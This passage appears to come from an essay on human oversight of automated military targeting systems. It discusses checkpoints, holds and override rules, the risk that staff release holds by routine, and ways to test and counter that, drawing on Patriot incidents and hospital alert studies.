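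If no commander chooses, the software's default settings apply. Under Sahoo's framework, developers would build the controls, procurement agencies would set many of the thresholds and commanders would set the budget for each mission. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, with logs that others can audit. They want more human involvement when the risk is high, and more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. The artillery mission is both risky and urgent, and they don't say which should count for more, so a commander has to decide that before the guns are due to fire.

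The rule could go out with the airspace control order, which normally covers 24 hours, so that someone reconsiders it every day. When a commander changes it mid-battle, each unit should acknowledge the change, since the officer in the F/A-18 case may not have known what mode his batteries were in.

### When overrides become routine

The most serious objection to all the rules with overrides is that staff will get used to releasing holds, and the block will become a warning that takes an extra click to dismiss. In the earlier example, 45 of the 121 unreconciled claims were false. If staff release 90% of holds without checking, about 40 of those 45 go ahead anyway. In Hawley's experience, people similarly treated the official requirement for "positive human control" of air defense systems as met even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

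The hospital evidence suggests that this depends on the design. Doctors in Cleveland rarely phoned to lift a block, while doctors in many other hospitals clicked past most warnings. Keeping holds rare should also help, since an officer with six a day has time to look into each one. Requiring evidence, such as a radar picture or a call to the unit, instead of a typed reason should help too.

A headquarters can check for routine overrides by planting false claims in exercises. If officers release nearly all of them, the commander can improve the logs, cut the number of holds or retrain the staff. Patriot crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's identifications, although Hawley found that the Army hadn't lengthened their training much. If none of these changes works, an advisory flag would be safer than the interlock, because the helicopter crews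 would at least know that nothing was holding the guns.
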